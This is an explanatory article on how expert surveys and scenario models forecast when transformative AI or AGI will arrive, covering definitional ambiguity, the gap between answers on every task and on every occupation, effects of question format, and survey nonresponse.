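# Expert Surveys and Scenario Estimates as Forecasts of Transformative AI

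## Two sources for a probability of transformative AI by a given year

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters also use narrower terms, chiefly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Officials, investors and laboratory leaders who have to plan around such systems want to know when to expect them. Nobody knows, so the useful answers give a probability that they will arrive by a given year. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave a typical estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036, which it restates in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*.

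A probability of transformative AI by a given year usually comes from either a survey of experts or a scenario estimate. A scenario estimate is a probability derived from an explicit structure of stages, rival routes or model parameters.

### Probabilities, curves and medians

A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2035 covers arrival in any year up to and including 2035, so a consistent forecaster's probability can only stay level or rise as the deadline moves later. Plotted against the deadline, these probabilities form a cumulative curve, F(t), the probability that transformative AI has arrived by the end of year t. The probability of arrival from 2031 through 2035 is F(2035) − F(2030). The median year is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the modal year, the most likely year of arrival, is the year in which F rises most. The curve doesn't have to reach 100%. If a forecaster sees a 15%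 chance that transformative AI is never built, their curve levels off at 85%.

Most published forecasts give a few points on the curve. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 asking respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines able to do most human jobs. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 90% point, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", meaning that they did not expect the probability to reach 90% in any year.

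Journalists and readers tend to keep only the median year, which loses most of the forecast. For example, two hypothetical forecasters at the end of 2026 could both give the end of 2040 as their median. The first thinks transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, a little under 5% if it has not arrived yet. The second expects progress to be slow and fairly predictable, and gives a bell curve centred on the end of 2040 with a standard deviation of five years.

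| Probability by the end of | Same chance every year | Bell curve around 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 2% |
| 2035 | 36% | 16% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 70% | 98% |

The two forecasters' probabilities of transformative AI by 2030 differ by a factor of about eight. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, the first forecaster's median becomes four years later, moving to 2044, while the second's moves by about two months. Real survey answers differ in the same way, but less. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, members of the Greek AI association and a group of highly cited authors both had a median of 2050 for the 50% point, but the 90% point was 2093 for the Greek group and 2070 for the cited authors.

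### Finished judgements and visible reasoning

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups, and those who replied picked their years from a menu. A survey like this collects respondents' conclusions but not their reasoning. Müller and Bostrom tried to capture some of that reasoning by asking which research approaches would contribute most, but the answers showed no relevant correlation with the predicted dates. The free-text remarks in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* include views that the medians leave out. One respondent compared the prospect with Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had found a barrier that few had expected. Another said they had no interest in the questions and no opinion about them.

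Forecasters can give the same date for quite different reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect human-level AI late because they think test scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean little. A year of rapid gains on tests should weaken the first belief but not the second, so it matters which one a respondent holds, and a survey answer without reasons doesn't show this.

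Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged that many, perhaps all, survey respondents were answering off the cuff, with little attempt to model the key factors or split the question into parts they could investigate. This is an impression, since he did not measure how hard they had thought, but it is plausible given that the web form was short. Surveys do have the advantage that they reach many people who have not all talked to one another and show how much their estimates differ.

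A scenario estimate splits the forecast into parts that readers can see. In the simplest version, forecasters list conditions that must all hold and multiply their probabilities. If the first has an 80% chance, the second a 50% chance given the first, and the third a 50% chance given both, the event has a 20% chance. A reader who would put the third at 80% can change that one number and get 32%. Other estimates average the results of rival models, weighted by the forecaster's credence in each. With 60% credence in a model that gives 10% by 2035 and 40% in one that gives 50%, the probability is 26%. Still others use simulation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values, and the share of runs that reach a milestone by a given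 year is the model's probability for that year.

Visible reasoning is still the reasoning of a few people, who chose the model's structure as well as its inputs and who sometimes adjust its output. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post of January 2026, reports that Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put the full automation of coding about a year and a half later than his own model's estimate. He put AI that matches top human experts across the board about a year and a half earlier than the model's estimate, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. So the kind of unstructured judgement that Karnofsky distrusted in surveys can still affect the final forecast, although here the post gives the adjustment and the reasons for it.

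### Stories without probabilities

"Scenario" also has an older meaning, a story about how the future might go. Such a narrative scenario follows one sequence of events from start to finish and does not by itself give a probability. The best-known example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the motive was a lack of good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

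A detailed story is almost always improbable. If it contains ten developments, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. The event at the end of the story could be more likely than that, since other sequences can also lead to it. The date in the story is also not necessarily its authors' forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the story's central event had already moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been inconvenient. Other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. That percentile is a probability, but it comes from the team's separate forecasts and cannot be derived from the plot.

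According to the AI Futures Project, articles in The Guardian and The Independent, among others, mistakenly compared the story's modal year with the date that the newer model gave when every parameter was set to its median value. These are different kinds of estimate, and a model run at median values can give a date far from the median of its simulations. A like-for-like comparison uses Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which was 2028 as of April 2025 and December 2030 as of January 2026. The AI Futures Project presents its later story, AI 2040: Plan A, as a recommendation, so 2040 is even less of a forecast date. In that story, the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040; without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

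### Uncertainty, disagreement and ambiguity

An average forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035 can come from two experts who both say 50%, or from one who says 10% and another who says 90%. The first two agree that the outcome is uncertain, whereas the other two are each fairly confident of opposite outcomes and neither believes the average. In the second case, the 50% describes the position of an onlooker who cannot tell which expert to trust.

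Scoring the average after the outcome is known will not reveal the difference. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast therefore scores 0.25 either way, while the confident experts, scored separately, would get 0.01 and 0.81.

The difference matters well before 2035, because experts so far apart probably expect different things along the way. Suppose the 90% expert gives some intermediate milestone an 80% chance of being reached by 2028, and the 10% expert gives it 20%. If the milestone is reached, an onlooker who began by trusting them equally should now give the 90% expert four times as much weight as the other. The weighted average then rises to 74%, even if neither expert changes their forecast. If the milestone is not reached, it drops to 26%. With two experts who both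 say 50% for the same reasons, the onlooker would have no such basis for trusting one more than the other. Asking the first pair to explain their forecasts would also be useful, since one of them may know something that the other does not.

Müller and Bostrom's figures reflect both individual uncertainty and disagreement between respondents. The median years given for 10% and 90% probability are 53 years apart, mostly because individual respondents were uncertain. The years they gave for 50% probability had a standard deviation of 153 years, which reflects disagreement. A minority of very late dates inflates that standard deviation (respondents could choose years up to 5000) and raises the mean to 2081, compared with a median of 2040.

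Ambiguity in the question is a third source of spread. The survey's definition depended on the phrase "typical human", and one expert wrote back that they could not say what that was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. Two respondents with identical beliefs about machines could read those words differently and give different years. The term "transformative AI" is also ambiguous. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use it for changes on the scale of electricity and others for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

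Ambiguity can pass for disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give the case of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because one is dating a capability and the other its consequences. Ambiguity can also fake agreement, when two people say 50% about different events. The review itself shows how easily the labels slip. In one passage it attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions", to a later survey that had asked about every task. (Language models drafted most of its text, as its authors disclose.)

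A more precise question removes ambiguity, but experts still disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They cite a 2025 expert panel on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The question leaves little room for misreading, yet one quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

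### Origins and current answers

Experts have been surveyed on the subject since at least the early 1970s, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before machines showed adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's survey set the pattern for modern ones by fixing the probabilities and asking for the year that matched each. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included a similar question with a refined definition. In May 2016 Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its historical scale and forecast at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years. He had consulted Müller and Bostrom's results but put more weight on long technical discussions with three young researchers. Longer, more formal estimates followed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power AI developers could afford with estimates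 of the computing power of the human brain, and reached a median of around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, and the AI Futures Project's 2025 models follow the same general approach.

Recent estimates range from 2027 to the middle of the century, though they are not all for quite the same event. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI, defined by a four-part test that includes robotics, a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave AI that can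 automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The commentator Zvi, who quotes them in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% that same month.

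## Defining the event before asking for a probability

Two people in 2040 could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether its effect on society was comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A forecaster therefore has to replace "transformative AI" with a checkable event, and the probability depends heavily on which event the forecaster chooses.

### What a definition has to settle

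The most important choice is what the system must be able to do. AI Impacts' definition covers every task that human workers do. The definition in OpenAI's charter covers "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify how much counts as most. Other definitions that Sarma and colleagues list cover a single activity, such as scientific research or AI research, which could speed up much else once machines do it. Under a loose enough definition, the event may already have happened. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought it already existed. The poll is small, but as many researchers would be very unlikely to say that machines already do every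 task better than people.

A definition also needs a standard of human ability. Müller and Bostrom used the typical human. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Sarma and colleagues describe, use a well-educated adult and score AI systems across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The AI Futures Project has a milestone for AI that at least matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some definitions also require machines to be cheaper than humans. A system that does a lawyer's work at ten times the lawyer's fee would fail such a definition, even though it has the capability.

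A definition of AGI that leaves out physical work excludes most of robotics from the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its median year applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Forecasters must also say whether the system only has to exist, has to be widely used, or has to have changed the economy.

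Somebody then has to judge whether the event has happened. Metaculus relies on written criteria. AI Impacts names no judge, so its respondents can only imagine the event happening. The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes lets its own Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) decide. It asked members what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's post *Introducing LEAP* at first described this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The expected share of the panel can differ greatly from the probability of the scenario. For example, a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

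Many published probabilities also depend on an assumption. AI Impacts told some respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". To get an unconditional probability from their answers, a reader has to supply two more numbers:

P(event) = P(no disruption) × P(event, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(event, given disruption)

Suppose a reader accepts a 50% chance of the event by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then. Their unconditional probability is 40%.

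### Every task or every occupation

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about machines that outperform people at everything. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury.

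*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, based on 774. Other rounds of the survey produced similar gaps. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports the results for both questions and says the survey's authors cannot fully explain the difference.

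| Survey round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because the two events look nearly equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would still need a person. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Deciding what to do next is arguably also a task, which weakens the objection that an occupation is more than its tasks because someone has to make those decisions and answer for the result.

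The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a poor guide to the difference in probability by a given date. The combined curves flatten in later decades, so a modest difference in probability becomes a huge difference in years. In the 2023 survey, the curves are 10 years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at the 50% level. The individual answers are easier to use. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the answers of respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates. For 20 years ahead, the median probability was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, and the means were 34.7% and 12.3%. The average estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2043 is therefore nearly three times as high with the HLMI question as with the FAOL question.

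### Possible explanations for the gap

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views about AI, and the gap has now appeared four times. But the questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters.

The averages for 20 years ahead can be used to estimate how likely disruption would have to be to explain the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and disruption always prevents it within that period, the chance of avoiding disruption must be 12.3/34.7, or about 35%. Respondents would therefore have to expect about a 65% chance of such severe disruption by 2043, or more if AI might arrive despite it. Fear of disruption may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

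The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also suggests, based on testing the questions, that respondents might have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The survey's other answers give this little support. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. When the FAOL group named occupations likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, whose work is more obviously physical, received 56.

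Respondents might also have taken "full automation" to mean that machines had replaced the workers, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Both questions included the same instruction, but "automation of labor" suggests that workers have been replaced in a way that "machine intelligence" does not.

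A further difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked that group when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to say when that would happen. By the time they reached FAOL they had a hard case in mind and had already put a date on it. The HLMI group had no such preparation, and may have pictured a generally very capable machine without going through the tasks that it would find hardest. One other result is consistent with this. Respondents put a 50% chance on AI solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, three years later than HLMI, although HLMI covers every task. (The comparison is loose, because solving a problem that has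 defeated every mathematician is arguably more than doing a human worker's job.)

The hard-case explanation seems the most promising, though the adoption reading probably contributes too. The 2023 survey cannot separate them because the extra questions always came with the FAOL wording. A cleaner experiment would give each definition to some people with those questions and to others without them. It would still be unclear which answers to trust, because thinking about hard cases could correct a careless early date, or it could make people focus on one hard-to-automate occupation and give too late a date.

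Adamczewski also found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, whereas the HLMI answers never split so sharply. Respondents could have interpreted the FAOL question in two different ways, or they could have interpreted it the same way and disagreed about the answer.

Grace and colleagues made a third estimate of the date by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This favours the earlier date only weakly, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

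Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of one event and gives their answers equal weight when combining them. Together with his other changes to the analysis, this gives a 50% chance of the event by 2073. He argues that most readers will remember only one figure, and that separate figures let them choose the one they like. Among 20 works citing the survey, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. His concern is reasonable, but he is only moderately confident that combining the answers is the right solution. If many of the FAOL group had a different event in mind, the combined curve isn't a forecast of either event.

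### Asking about graded levels

Another approach is to ask about several levels of capability and let readers pick the one they need. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The paper defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, but the questionnaire didn't use the term. Respondents forecast when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. "Narrow" scenarios allowed many specialised systems to cover the tasks between them, while "broad" scenarios, used only for the 90% and 99% levels, required a single system with wide abilities. The table gives the median number of years from 2018 to each probability.

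| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | Broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | Broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The years given a 50% probability range from 2028 to 2068, depending on the level. Requiring a single system changes the dates less than raising the share of tasks does. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018, so the forecasts imply about 25 years to get from there to 90% and about another 25 to get from 90% to 99%. Fifteen people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as "never". All fifteen did so for the 99% levels, but only five for narrow systems that do half of all tasks.

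These answers may also help explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If going from 90% to 99% of tasks adds 25 years, the last 1% should add more. Yet AI Impacts' 2016 respondents gave a 50% date 45 years away for HLMI, which covers every task, while the 2018 group gave 50 years for 99%. This suggests that many people who answer the HLMI question do not take "every" literally, and that people who have just named the last occupation to be automated are more likely to. The evidence is weak, because the two samples differ and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not require machines to be cheaper. The last few tasks hardly matter for transformative AI, since an economy in which machines can do 90% of paid tasks could change enormously while some occupations still need people.

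Graded levels have problems of their own. Respondents saw the levels in ascending order and may have spaced their dates to look consistent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted unique tasks, but half of all unique tasks could account for far more or far less than half of working hours or pay. They also asked what machines could do, although their definition of transformative AI involves replacing people.

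### Capability, deployment and economic change

Sarma and colleagues keep such differences apart by dividing the path to a transformed society into three stages. Capability existence is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI has a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

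For any one capability, these stages come in order, so a later stage can't be more likely than an earlier one to be reached by a given year. The delay between stages can greatly change a forecast. On the 2023 survey's curve, HLMI has a 20% chance of existing by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047. If deployment always took 16 years, the chance of HLMI being widely deployed by 2047 would be only 20%.

Nobody knows how long the delay will be. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A delay of that length would account for about 30% to 60% of the 69-year gap if the FAOL group had adoption in mind. The delay could be shorter for AI, since very capable systems might help with their own deployment. ChatGPT also reached 100 million users within two months, though this is better evidence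 of how fast software can spread than of how fast firms can reorganise around it.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so it belongs to the third stage, whereas HLMI and FAOL belong to the first. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 therefore does not imply a 50% chance of transformative AI by then. That figure could be too high for transformative AI because deployment takes time, or too low because less capable systems might transform the economy before any machine can do every task.

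Some forecasters define the event by economic growth, often as a tenfold increase in the growth rate. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows 30% a year doubles in under three. This definition measures the effect on society directly, and official statistics could largely show whether it has been met. But the statistics arrive late, and the forecaster still has to say how long the faster growth must last and how to tell whether AI caused it. Laws or material shortages could also hold growth down long after machines could do the work.

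The right stage to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, while education and labour policy can follow economic effects. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

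### How surveys and scenario estimates handle ambiguity

Researchers can randomly vary a question's wording and measure the effect, as AI Impacts did, but each version then gets fewer answers, and the results don't show which version is more accurate. With only one wording, researchers can't tell whether answers differ because respondents disagree or because they interpret the question differently. Comparisons over time are reliable only if the wording stays the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that a 2019 follow-up survey kept the name HLMI but changed its definition.

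A scenario estimate usually starts from one fixed definition, so ambiguity about the event affects the choice of threshold but not the spread of the results. In the last section's simplest example, three conditions with chances of 80%, 50% and 50% gave 20%. If the third condition is that robots can do the physical work, a reader who cares only about cognitive work can drop it and get 40%.

The choice of threshold also shifts the dates forecast by growth models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple model in which the speed-up that programmers get from AI, minus one, grows exponentially until it reaches the level set for an "automated coder". A hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 16 in two years and 64 in three. If the authors set the threshold at 16, a reader who thinks 64 is right should add a year to every date in the forecast, however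 narrow the published range. The authors can easily rerun such a model with other thresholds, but readers will not see the effect unless the authors publish the results.

### A checklist for reading a published forecast

- Find the exact wording of the question or milestone. Summaries often change it, and two forecasts with the same label may be about different events.
- Check whether the system has to do every task, most tasks or a stated share of them, and whether physical work counts.
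- Look for the human standard (a typical person, a professional or the best expert) and for any requirement that machines be cheaper.
- Decide whether the date is for a system that exists, one in wide use or one that has changed the economy. If your decision depends on a later stage, allow for the delay.
- Ask who will judge the outcome, and whether the figure is a probability or a prediction of how many people on a panel will agree.
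- Note any assumption, such as undisrupted science or arrival before 2100, and put your own probability on it.
- For a survey, find out what respondents answered just before and whether another group saw a different wording.
- For a scenario estimate, see how far the date moves when the threshold changes.

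## Surveying AI researchers

After defining the event, a forecaster can ask people who know the technology when they expect it to happen. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and her research project AI Impacts have run four times with nearly the same questions.

| Round | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI |
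|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Some of these figures appear differently elsewhere. Press reports often give 2059 for the 2022 round, which was the original result. It became 2060 after Grace and colleagues cleaned the data further and made small changes to their code. For the latest round, Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, from which AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The 10% response rate counts all the replies. If mistaken invitations were equally common among people who didn't reply, the rate for eligible researchers was also about 10%. (AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't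 be right, since its own 2023 round was larger.)

### Choosing and inviting respondents

AI Impacts selects experts by publication venue rather than by reputation. It invites everyone who published in a fixed list of leading venues in a recent year and whose email address it can find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and a journal, JMLR. Anyone can check this rule, and it stops the organisers from filling the sample with people they know. It also means that AI Impacts invites a student who was the fourth author of one paper but not a senior engineer who publishes nothing.

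The 2023 survey added new venues, which could have changed the results even if no researcher had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues therefore compared respondents from the old and new venues and found similar opinions, so the added venues probably don't explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts sent 20,066 email invitations. Of these, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people responded.

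The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". Grace explains in *FAQ* that this was deliberately vague because the survey also asks about human extinction, and people who knew that in advance might accept or decline because of their views on it. Some recipients could still guess the topic, since the invitation links to earlier rounds and some recognise the organisers as members of the AI safety community. But response rates were similar when AI Impacts used different logos and affiliations.

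In 2023 AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, which they could take as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation. The payment is meant to attract people who have no particular interest in the subject and would otherwise not spend 15 minutes on the survey. AI Impacts also announces the survey beforehand and sends many reminders. The payments alone cost around $100,000. A forecaster with a smaller budget would probably do better to invite fewer people and follow up with them properly than to email everyone once.

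### Random assignment

Before each launch, the organisers watch test respondents take the survey and ask them to say aloud what they think each question means. The survey contains far more questions than one person could answer in 15 minutes, so software shows most of them to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, each person gave dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Grace reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, contrary to some critics who inferred from the small number of answers to individual questions that many respondents had skipped them.

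Random assignment also lets AI Impacts compare answers to different versions of a question, as it did with HLMI and full automation of labor.

The 95% confidence interval around the average HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects only the larger number of respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise. It does not show that researchers had become more certain or were closer to agreement, and their individual curves were still spread widely.

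### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent sees only one format throughout the survey, to avoid confusion.

For a consistent forecaster the format should make no difference. Both formats ask for three points on the same cumulative curve, and a person who believes that there is a 50% chance within 20 years should say so either way. The 2023 medians show that respondents in general don't work like this:

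| Format | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 50% within 20 years |
| Fixed years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

These medians can be compared directly, without curve fitting. Anyone whose 50% date is 20 years away or sooner gives HLMI at least a 50% probability within 20 years, or by 2043. Half of the fixed-probabilities group gave such a date, so that group's median probability for 2043 was 50%. The median was 30% in the fixed-years group, although the researchers had been split in half at random.

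Grace and colleagues report a similar contrast after fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years for the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups and falls between their results.

The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same effect. The 2019 follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues is harder to compare with these rounds because they reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts does not treat that survey as part of the series.

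Nobody has established why the format matters so much. It may be because the fixed-probabilities format assumes that there is some year by which the respondent will be 90% sure of HLMI. A doubtful respondent has to name that year, whereas the fixed-years format lets them enter three low probabilities. Respondents may also treat the figures in the question as hints about which answers are sensible. Both explanations are guesses, and the survey wasn't designed to test them.

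Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't remove the error. If respondents' considered view is the 30% that the fixed-years format produced, averaging it with 50% gives 40%, which is still ten points too high. New surveys should use both formats and publish both sets of answers, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the format.

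The effect also makes surveys harder to compare. Müller and Bostrom asked only for dates at fixed probabilities, and their median date of 2040 was about 27 years away at the time. If the format mattered as much for their respondents as it did in 2023, asking for probabilities by fixed years would have produced a date in the 2060s.

The fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is too large for this problem to explain. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and the change among people who saw fixed probabilities was much larger than chance would normally produce (p = 0.0001). Even the fixed-years group's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

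### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation did not take the survey. This matters only if their views differ from those of the people who did, but if so it could matter a lot. Respondents who saw the fixed-years format gave HLMI an average probability of 34.7% within 20 years. Suppose the people who didn't respond would have averaged 17%. The average for everyone invited would then be

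0.15 × 34.7% + 0.85 × 17% ≈ 20%

Grace replies that the response rate was normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median rate of 26%, but led her to expect only around 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger, had a rate of 4%. These comparisons are good evidence that AI Impacts recruited competently, but they provide little evidence about whether the 85% who didn't respond would have given the same dates.

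Grace's evidence about people who started the survey is more useful. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. If another 4% or so skipped a typical question, about 91 of every 100 people who started would have answered it. Even if the other nine would all have given the latest dates, the true median would be the 50th earliest of the 91 recorded answers, or roughly their 55th percentile. Dropouts therefore can't have shifted the median far. Others opened the survey and left without answering anything, but Grace estimates that they were only about 15% of those who looked at the questions.

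AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, but they made up only around a tenth of the population. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. The difference is probably small. If 35% of respondents had studied in Asia, for example, the share among all invitees would be about 42%, and correcting for those seven percentage points would move the average date by less than a year.

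Demographic checks can't detect a difference in opinion between people who are alike in age, sex and education. Researchers who worry about AI risk are probably keener to respond, and a few wrote to AI Impacts to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is strong evidence against the claim that worried researchers produced the extinction result. It is weaker evidence that the dates are unbiased, because excitement about fast progress could draw people to a survey on "the future of AI progress" even if they had never worried about the risks.

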